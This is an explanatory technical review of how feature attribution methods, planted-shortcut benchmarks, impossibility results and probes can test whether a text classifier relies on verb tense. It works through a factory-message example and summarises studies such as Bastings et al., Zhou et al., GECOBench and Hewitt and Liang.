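| Method | Treatment of the other features | Past verb | Damage word | Adverb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Stay in place | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | Keep their actual values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | Move from the baseline together | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Shapley values | Join in every possible order | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
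| LIME (weights as above) | Vary, mostly close to the full text | 2.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

### When two clues do the same job

Suppose the output is max(*P*, *A*), so that either a past verb or a past-time adverb is enough to make it 1. Removing only the past tense or only the adverb from "The pump failed yesterday" leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero. But the same model depends entirely on tense when it classifies "The pump failed".

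Shapley values give each clue a score of one half, because whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. This shows that the model can use tense, but changing only the tense of this message would not change the output, as occlusion correctly indicates.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree too. If the output is the larger of a tense signal of 1 and an adverb signal of 3, integrated gradients assign tense 0, because the adverb signal is larger along the whole path. The Shapley value of tense is 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with a minimum instead of a maximum, and say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

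### The choice of baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score means little unless the analyst reports them. Their simplest example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both to 0, integrated gradients give each input a score of one half. If the baseline sets the first input to 1 and the second to 0, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. Likewise, if the factory chose a baseline message with a past-tense verb, tense would score 0 however strongly the model relied on it.

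Text has no obvious baseline, whereas a black image is a plausible one for a picture. Sundararajan and colleagues replace each token's embedding with zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values, so zero represents unimportance. Other analysts use a padding token or average over texts from the training data.

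When an attribution method averages over training data, a feature's score depends on its average value in that data. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If tense were coded as 1 for past and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 2, and half of all messages were in the past tense, a past-tense message would get a tense score of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Any other message would get 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, so the absence of a past-tense verb also affects the score.

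The analyst must also decide which replacement words to allow. Suppose software removes "failed" from "The pump failed yesterday" and fills the gap with verbs from other messages. If it draws them at random, it will produce texts such as "The pump fails yesterday", which rarely if ever appear in the model's training data. If it draws only verbs that go with "yesterday", nearly all of them will be in the past tense, so the tense will seldom change and the method will assign it little importance. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers defend both approaches, some to isolate each feature's effect on the output and others to keep the inputs realistic.

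The most direct baseline for tense is the same message in another tense. If "The pump fails" is the baseline for "The pump failed", only one token differs, and a method that satisfies completeness assigns the whole change in output to that token. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values then all give the same number. But an analyst could get that number without an attribution method by running the model on both sentences and comparing the outputs, as tests based on rewritten sentences do.

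### Why tense is harder to score than a word

Token scores work well for finding shortcuts that consist of a single word. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the model treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. An analyst who sees a high score on a name can tell what the problem is.

Tense has no token of its own. Endings, irregular forms and auxiliaries can all mark it, and sometimes nothing visible does. For example, in "The valve shut", the only sign of the past tense is the missing "-s", which the present would need because the subject is singular.

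Even when one token marks the tense, it usually carries a lexical meaning as well. In "The pump failed yesterday", the token "failed" is both the past verb and the damage word. Masking it lowers the output of the three-feature model from 3 to −1. With the two tokens as players, the Shapley values are 3.5 for "failed" and 0.5 for "yesterday". Now consider a second model, which ignores tense:

*f* = −1 + 3*D* + *DA*

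The second model's output for the same message is also 3 and falls to −1 without "failed", and its Shapley values are the same, 3.5 and 0.5. The two models therefore have identical token scores, even though only the first uses tense.

Swapping words reveals the difference. If "fails" replaces "failed", the first model's output drops to 0 and the second model's stays at 3. If "ran" replaces "failed", which keeps the tense but removes the damage, the first model's output drops only to 2 and the second model's to −1. (A real model might also react to the clash between "fails" and "yesterday", so a careful tester would choose a message without the adverb.)

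### Pooling scores by grammatical form

Scores for one message are little evidence of how a classifier behaves in general, so researchers combine scores from a whole dataset. Software first tags every token by part of speech, such as VBD for a past-tense verb or VBZ for a present-tense form like "fails". The researchers then average the scores of all tokens with the same tag. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) did this for the task of judging whether a text reported a significant difference. Particles such as "not" had very high average scores, which the paper describes as encouraging because the answer often depends on them.

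An average for VBD is harder to interpret. Suppose that "failed" and "leaked" score 3 each, while "was" and "asked" score 0. The average is 1.5, but the model is probably responding to words for damage rather than to tense, since "was" and "asked" are also in the past tense. Comparing "failed" with "fails" and "leaked" with "leaks" would be more informative than comparing all VBD tokens with all VBZ tokens. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. If the past tense scores 2 in half of the messages and −2 in the rest, its average is 0. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but loses the direction of the effect.

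Pooling can also hide which word is responsible. *CoBA* (2025) reports that the mix of parts of speech among the highest-scoring words differed between models. In a film review that mentioned Nancy Drew, integrated gradients ranked "Nancy" as the most important word for BERT. An analyst who saw only a high average for proper nouns would not know which name to investigate.

Tags do not match tenses exactly either. *Forecasting with Economic News* (2022) counts past-tense verbs and past participles as past, present-tense verbs and *-ing* forms as present, and modal verbs as future. This may be good enough for a rough summary of news text, but in the factory's messages it would count "leaking" in "was leaking" as present and "replaced" in "Damaged seals must be replaced" as past. Pooling attribution scores with this mapping would credit these words' scores to the wrong tense.

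Another option is to remove the vocabulary before training. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) examines BERT classifiers that detect whether a German text is a translation. Earlier work with integrated gradients had found that words such as "Barcelona" revealed that a text was translated from Spanish. The 2023 study replaced each word with a grammatical tag, trained a version of BERT on the resulting texts, and ranked the tags with integrated gradients. In this model, a high score for the past-tense tag cannot come from the meaning of "failed". But a model trained only on tags has to rely on grammar, so the result may not apply to a model trained on words.

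### Classifiers that count grammatical forms

*Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (September 2026) sorts sentences by whether they are mainly about the past, present or future. Its classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, also receives no words, only 101 counts for each sentence, which cover 49 part-of-speech tags, 45 grammatical relations and 7 patterns that express the future. The past-tense tag had the highest average absolute SHAP value over many sentences, at 1.66, followed by the base form of the verb and then modal verbs.

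Because the input is only the number of past-tense verbs, this score does not depend on which words the text uses. It still cannot show whether using tense is legitimate, as it is here, or a shortcut, as it would be when sorting mechanical from electrical faults.

A past-tense tag does not always indicate past meaning. In the paper's examples, "had" in "We had better buy a car" and "were" in "If we were to buy a car" both count as past-tense verbs, although neither refers to the past. The classifier can correct for this only through its other counts. The dataset may also have affected the ranking, because about a fifth of the 1,799 sentences came from templates such as "I will go to Paris next week". When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the highest-ranked features, accuracy rose until they had included about 40, so the verb forms at the top of the list do not explain its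 performance on their own.

### Disagreement over word classes

Attribution methods also differ in the kinds of tokens they favour. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SNLI and compared six methods on it. They looked at the four highest-scoring tokens in each sentence pair. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, about 10% of these were punctuation. Nearly every sentence ends in a full stop, so punctuation could hardly help the model predict the label. They conclude that the preference comes from the methods.

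The contrast was clearest in determiner-noun phrases such as "the ships". Among 1,963 such phrases, the plain gradient picked the noun 99% of the time. In almost half of those cases, gradient times input picked the determiner. Similarly, in "was leaking", one method might highlight "was", which marks the tense, while another highlights "leaking", which names the fault. Two analysts using different methods could then reach opposite conclusions about whether the model relies on tense.

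Kamp and colleagues found that attribution methods agreed more when compared on phrases instead of tokens. On a scale from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement, pairs of methods averaged 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. Random choices would score about 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement was modest in both cases. Using phrases also makes it harder to isolate tense, because a score for the phrase "was leaking" again combines the tense with the fault.

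Agreement between methods does not show that they are right. LIME and SHAP agreed most closely, at 0.78 on tokens, but both work by removing words, so they may share the same errors.

### Interactions between words

A list of separate scores cannot show that the past verb and the adverb work together. Interaction scores measure how far the effect of a pair differs from the sum of its members' effects:

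interaction of *P* and *A* = *f*(both) − *f*(only *P*) − *f*(only *A*) + *f*(neither)

In the three-feature model, this is 1, the size of the *PA* term. In the model that takes the maximum, it is −1 because each clue makes the other redundant. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all combinations of the remaining features.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested whether interaction scores can recover a known grammar. They trained small networks to recognise strings from artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes. One language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, so each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. They scored each method by how highly it ranked the partner, where 1 means always first and about 0.5 is what guessing would give.

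With a baseline of zeros, five methods scored between 0.47 and 0.68. The results improved greatly when the baseline replaced each bracket with its counterpart of the other type, such as an opening square bracket with an opening round one. The Shapley interaction index and a simpler method that removes two brackets at once then scored a perfect 1, and a version of integrated gradients for pairs reached 0.84. This replacement resembles swapping "failed" for "fails", since it changes one property of the input and preserves the structure.

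No such swap exists for natural language in general, so the researchers used other baselines for a RoBERTa model that classifies English sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, as "pump" depends on "failed". The zero baseline was among the best on this test, with a score of 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index, compared with about 0.70 when replacement words were drawn from a large collection of books. A baseline that fails on an artificial language may therefore do well on English, and perhaps the reverse. The English scores are also harder to judge, because the model may legitimately connect words that have no direct grammatical link.

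### Models that generate their answer

A large language model can classify a message by writing the label, perhaps after a short explanation. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things. For the factory, they might be as follows.

| What to specify | Example |
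|---|---|
| The score | The log-probability of the label |
| What stays fixed | The explanation the model has already written |
| The output to explain | The word "report" |
| The generation process | One token after another |
| What can receive credit | Only the words of the staff member's message |

The last choice matters because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%, with most of the rest going to formatting tokens. If a model wrote "This describes a past fault" before the label "report", the word "past" could receive more attribution than "failed", even if the model wrote "past" because the message contained "failed".

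Nguyen then kept the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt. This changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one. Scoring only the prompt leaves out any influence that tense has through the explanation. To include that influence, the analyst would have to explain the whole response instead of the final label. The ranking also depended on the choice of score, with a correlation of only 0.57 between the rankings for a word's logit and its log-probability.

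Completeness can fail in these models too. Nguyen tested a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Along the path from the baseline, the model can switch abruptly between subnetworks, and gradients do not capture the jump. With 200 steps, the median gap between the total of the scores and the actual change in output was 47%. Holding the choice of subnetworks constant reduced the gap to 17%. The rankings were still useful, because removing tokens in order of their scores worked better than removing them at random for 91% of the outputs tested. Scores like these might correctly rank "failed" above "pump" without showing how much of the output depends on either.

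## Do attribution methods find shortcuts that are known to be there?

When two attribution methods disagree about a message, human judgement is a poor guide to which is right, because a model can reach the correct label from clues that no person would use. Sarpong and Commey note that methods that score well on technical measures often fail to pick out the words that people mark as evidence. In such cases, the method may be wrong, or the model may have relied on other words.

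Researchers get around this problem by planting a shortcut. They add a feature to the training data that reveals the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the feature near the top.

### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented tokens in three English datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), longer film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and gave each copy the label that the tokens dictated. If the two main tokens are called Zero and One, the three shortcuts worked like this:

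- **Single token:** Zero indicates one label and One indicates the other.
- **Token in context:** Zero and One indicate the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first indicates the label.

The ordered pair is the most like tense, which also depends on how words combine.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that their models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained the planted tokens, models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have indicated the label.

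A planted clue is a weaker test if the ordinary words also predict the label, because a model could then be accurate without the clue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by scrambling the labels before planting the clue. With two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. Without the clue, a model's expected accuracy is then at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger, so the limit is 50% when *r* is 0.5. A model could still exceed the limit by chance on a small test set, but the probability of guessing at least 60% of 200 labels correctly is only about 3 in 1,000.

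They advise developers to train a model that is certain to use a known feature, and to check that the attribution method highlights that feature, before they examine a real model. The factory could do this for tense by taking messages that make sense in either the past or the present, labeling them "report" or "instruction" at random, and putting the main verbs of the "reports" in the past and the others in the present. Commands such as "Close the valve" would be excluded because they have no past tense. A model that scored well above 50% would have to be using tense or something that changed along with it. Since the labels were assigned at random, the meaning of "fail" could not help the model, so a good method should highlight "failed" because of its tense. In the factory's ordinary messages, a high score for "failed" could come from either its meaning or its tense.

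### Which methods find planted words?

Bastings and colleagues measured what fraction of the planted tokens came at the top of each ranking. For a two-token shortcut, they checked the two highest-scoring tokens, so a method that found only one of the planted tokens scored 0.5. The table shows their results on the longer film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older network that processes text word by word.

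| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
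| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The "gradient length" in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a token's gradient. It was the best choice for BERT, where it reached at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. With the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two tokens. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length gave only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled out.

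A method that finds single tokens may therefore still miss a combination of tokens, and a method that suits one model may fail on another. The best method for BERT uses the length of a gradient, which is never negative, so it cannot show whether the past tense pushes a message towards "report" or "instruction". Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

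Tokens that always reveal the label are an extreme case. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names, which are closer to the clues in real data. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews, and put one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. These names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. The model correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% when they mentioned the "negative" actor. For negative reviews, the "positive" actor reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. In another experiment, each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched its usual label only 80% of the time. The names still reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

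Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect inside the model by copying the activations of individual components from one version of a review to another. The components that mattered most were the feed-forward block in the first layer, which processes each token separately, and a few attention heads in late layers, which move information between tokens. They copied the relevant activations into reviews that named a random person instead of the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off the attention heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6.

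They used this finding to build a new attribution method that scores each token by how much label information these heads take from it. The new method and LIME both distinguished the planted actor from random names better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap between the two sets of scores and needed one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

The new method might still highlight the wrong word when a classifier relies on tense. In the rating "4/10", it gave "10" a higher score than "4", because the model can interpret the rating only after processing both numbers. For "was leaking", it might similarly highlight "leaking" instead of "was". Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the method could even highlight the full stop at the end of a sentence if the model gathers information about the whole sentence there.

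### When the clue is something missing

Present-tense verbs often have no ending, as in "The valves leak". If a classifier treats messages without a past-tense verb as instructions, that shortcut may be harder to detect with attribution methods because it depends on a word being absent.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart images of similar bird species, after scrambling the labels and adding an alteration such as a watermark or blur to one class. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69% of its total score in the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. A perfect method would have placed nearly all of it there. The methods often detected a watermark's presence as a clue better than its absence.

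Xie and Al-Moubayed report a similar gap for text in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used pairs of sentences that differed by one piece of sentiment and scored features extracted from GPT-2's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 at finding sentiment they had added and 0.52 at finding where they had removed it. These scores were for internal features rather than words, so the result is only indirect evidence about highlighted text. It still suggests that the factory should examine its past-tense messages as well as the present-tense ones the classifier gets wrong.

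### Articles and pronouns as stand-ins for tense

Grammatical markers are harder to interpret than actors' names because they occur throughout a text and reveal little about its topic. Zhou and colleagues tested one such marker by giving beer reviews random labels, then changing every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. Their networks exceeded 97% accuracy, so the networks must have used the articles.

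These networks combined the words of a review using attention weights, which some analysts treat as importance scores. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs, so an analyst looking at the weights would hardly have noticed the articles. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words and classify the text using only those. Nearly all of these models selected the articles correctly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, some models also selected articles from the other half. The text experiments did not cover gradients, LIME or SHAP.

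The closest published counterpart to a benchmark for tense is *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), which is about grammatical gender. It uses 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries, each rewritten in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt" and "They touch the heart of their Aunt". The classifier had to identify the version. Only the changed words differed between versions, so those were the words an attribution method should pick out. A second dataset changed every gendered word, so that "Aunt" became "Uncle" in the male version.

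The researchers measured the share of the total attribution score that fell on the changed words. The fine-tuned BERT models were at least 90% accurate, yet when only the words for the subject changed, most methods gave those words less than a quarter of the total. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, but had done poorly on BERT in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, settings and measures, so neither ranking can be relied on to show which method would best detect a classifier's use of tense.

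For BERT, none of the attribution methods performed as well as simply calculating how strongly each word correlated with the label, which does not involve the model. The benchmark counts an attribution as correct if it highlights a word that predicts the label, whether or not the model uses that word. If a model relied on "kitchen" because of a stereotype, a method that correctly highlighted "kitchen" would score lower.

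A benchmark for tense could pair "The pump failed" with "The pump fails", but it would need several precautions:

- **Clues that change with tense:** "yesterday" fits only one version, so sentences should not contain it. The *-s* in "fails" is also a clue, and plural sentences such as "The pumps fail" would make it less reliable. The gender dataset has a similar complication, since changing "she" to "they" also changes "touches" to "touch".
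- **The correct answer:** in "did not close" and "does not close", only the auxiliary differs. The benchmark would have to specify whether a method should highlight "did" or the whole verb phrase.
- **Identical forms:** "The valves shut" can be past or present, so it cannot be part of a pair.
- **Other verbs in the sentence:** a harder version would change only the main verb, as in "The pump that failed last week is running" and "The pump that failed last week was running".
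- **Proof of reliance:** the researchers would have to confirm that changing the tense changes the model's output. Correlation with the label is not enough.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers could assign labels at random and then make each text's tense match its label, as in the factory's dry run. If the label were the tense itself, using tense would not be a shortcut.

### Can users find a shortcut that they do not suspect?

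In all these tests, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution would help someone who didn't know, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and made one class recognisable by a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on this signal if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the class it marked more than 85% of the time.

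They compared the highlighted images in three ways and described similarity scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for four gradient-based methods on the hand X-rays with a tag.

| What they compared | Similarity | What a high value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights from the tag-reliant model on tagged images, and an ideal explanation that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | The method finds a known shortcut |
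| Highlights from the tag-reliant model and a normal model, on images without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | The method gives no warning of an unknown shortcut |
| Highlights from the normal and tag-reliant models, on tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | The method raises false alarms |

The methods found the tag moderately well when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for models that ignored it. All of them did poorly on the blurred background. On images without a tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so their highlights differed between the two models. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods would not reveal an unknown shortcut. The scores alone do not prove this, but a user who has only one model would have no other model to compare it with.

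Their experiment with 200 people gives more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with highlighted images, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The highlights made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw results from a method that measures reliance on a concept chosen in advance.

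The study covers only images, but the problem is probably at least as serious for tense. A user who sees "failed", "leaked" and "stopped" highlighted could easily conclude that the classifier recognises faults. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

Some practical systems combine attribution with a list of suspect words. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) masks a word in a hospital model's input if the word has a high SHAP score and is on a prepared list of terms about going home. For example, it masks "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". Such a list can catch time words, but it would miss tense unless it included verb forms.

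### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

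The theorem also requires that the feature can take many values, that the baseline includes values far from the actual one, and that the type of model can represent piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

The proof uses the fact that a score depends on the model's behaviour far from the example. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and contributes *g*(*x*) to the output independently of the other features. Its score must be *g*(1) − *g*(0), whether *g* is rising, falling or flat near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the example and any score, some model has both.

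This limits every test that uses only the score. Call the test's sensitivity the rate at which it detects reliance when it exists, and its specificity the rate at which it clears a model that has none. If both rates have to hold for every possible model, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well. A test that always detected reliance would also raise a false alarm every time for some models without it.

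The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods may do better on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, but Bastings and colleagues showed that integrated gradients sometimes find planted tokens there.

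If tense is simply past or not past, it has too few values for the theorem to apply directly, but interactions between features can cause the same problem. Let *P* be 1 if a message has a past-tense verb, *A* be 1 if it has a past-time adverb, and the output be

*f* = −*P* + 2*PA*

For a message with both the past tense and the adverb, the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the past tense a score of 0, because it lowers the output when the adverb is absent and raises it by the same amount when the adverb is present. But the model does rely on the past tense in this message, since removing it alone would lower the output from 1 to 0.

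The theorem still applies when an analyst chooses a specific feature in advance but looks only at its attribution score. The analyst can instead change that feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such runs will detect reliance. In their example with ten continuous features, about 20,000 runs detect it more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so searching for unknown shortcuts this way soon becomes impractical. Testing one message for reliance on tense takes only two runs, one for each version.

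### Tests on larger models

The planted-shortcut studies of text used models that are small by current standards, and most date from 2021 to 2025. Recent work on larger models often evaluates attribution differently, by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) did this with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar measure on six language models. Zhou and colleagues point out that such tests, like occlusion, fail when two clues are redundant, because the first one removed looks unimportant.

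*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) comes closer to a planted test because it uses texts with added distractors. On these texts, gradient-based and attention-based methods failed to single out the relevant words for models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The paper's own method did best, so an independent comparison would be useful.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a planted trigger that made them continue a text in French. It warns that an internal feature in a late layer can score highly because it helps produce the French words, even if changing it does not control the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A successful dry run at the factory would therefore be encouraging,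 but the method might still miss a weaker reliance on tense in the real classifier.

### What a high or low score for tense means

A high score for "failed" is a good reason to test whether the classifier relies on tense, but it isn't proof, because the score may reflect the verb's meaning or a tendency of the method to highlight verbs. Even when a classifier does rely on a feature, that feature may be legitimate evidence for the label. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models less biased, treats the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores as shortcuts without making this distinction. In a film review, those words could include "not", which can legitimately change the sentiment.

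A dry run can show how much weight to give a score. Suppose the factory trains 20 models that rely on tense and 20 that do not, and an attribution method gives tense a high score in 18 of the first group and 8 of the second. A high score is then 2.25 times as likely if a model relies on tense. If the probability of reliance was 50% beforehand, a high score would raise it to 69% and a low score would reduce it to 14%. If the method gave high scores equally often in both groups, as in the worst case of the theorem, the score would not change the probability.

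These percentages would apply to the real classifier only if it resembled the models in the dry run. A low score is especially weak evidence if most messages contain both a past-tense verb and a word like "yesterday".

Attribution is more useful for deciding what to test next. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to choose which words to change, then checks how the model responds. These tests showed that some models relied too heavily on names and topical keywords. For the factory, a high score on "failed" would be a reason to try "fails" and "ran" in its place.

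## What does finding tense inside a model show?

Attribution methods score the words of a message. Researchers can also check whether the activations the model computes from those words carry information about tense. If they do, researchers can then alter that information and see whether the output changes.

### How a probe for tense works

To build a probe, a researcher collects sentences labelled "past" or "present", runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the tense from the saved activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

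score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score means "past". Other probes have a hidden layer of their own and can pick up more complicated patterns. The probe's accuracy on new sentences measures how well the activations encode tense. If half the sentences are in the past tense, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

High accuracy may only mean that the probe has memorised words. Activations usually reveal which words a sentence contains, so a probe could learn that "failed" and "leaked" went with "past" in its training data and recognise them again in the test. To prevent this, researchers use a lexical split, which keeps the main verbs of the test sentences out of the training sentences. A probe that has seen "failed" and "leaked" then has to classify "cracked". (It could still learn some other property that happened to go with tense in its training data.)

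Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For tense, a coin toss might label "failed" as present and "leaks" as past. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

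They tried this with part-of-speech tags and ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

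A control task that assigns each word a random label cannot be combined with a lexical split, because no probe can predict the random label of a word absent from the training data. A study of tense therefore has to run the two checks separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but they have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags must be due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed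 to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The easier tense is to extract from the activations, the fewer bits are needed.

### Tense in models that have no use for it

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model relies on the feature the probe detects. They trained models on data in which tense could not help choose a label. From MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The rule they used to identify tense, based on part-of-speech tags, agreed with an existing set of tense labels 89% of the time. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the models for tense, with a lexical split.

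One model added up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The others were LSTMs that processed the sentence in both directions and summarised it in different ways. All of them started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers learned earlier from a large body of text.

| Model | Probe accuracy after training on ordinary pairs | Probe accuracy after training on past-tense pairs |
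|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| LSTM, average of its states | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| LSTM, maximum of its states | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Probes recovered tense almost equally well whether or not tense varied in the training data, probably because most of the information comes straight from the words. The sum of word vectors in the first row ignores word order, yet it encodes tense about as well as any of the LSTMs.

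Ravichander and colleagues tested this by starting from random vectors and letting NLI training adjust them. With the full MultiNLI dataset, probe accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the sum of word vectors and from 82.5% to 61.4% for the LSTM that averages its states, so most of the tense information had come from the earlier training on general text. The remaining information did not depend on the task either. With random vectors and the smaller datasets, probe accuracy for the averaging LSTM was 63.8% after training on ordinary pairs and 63.1% after training on past-tense pairs.

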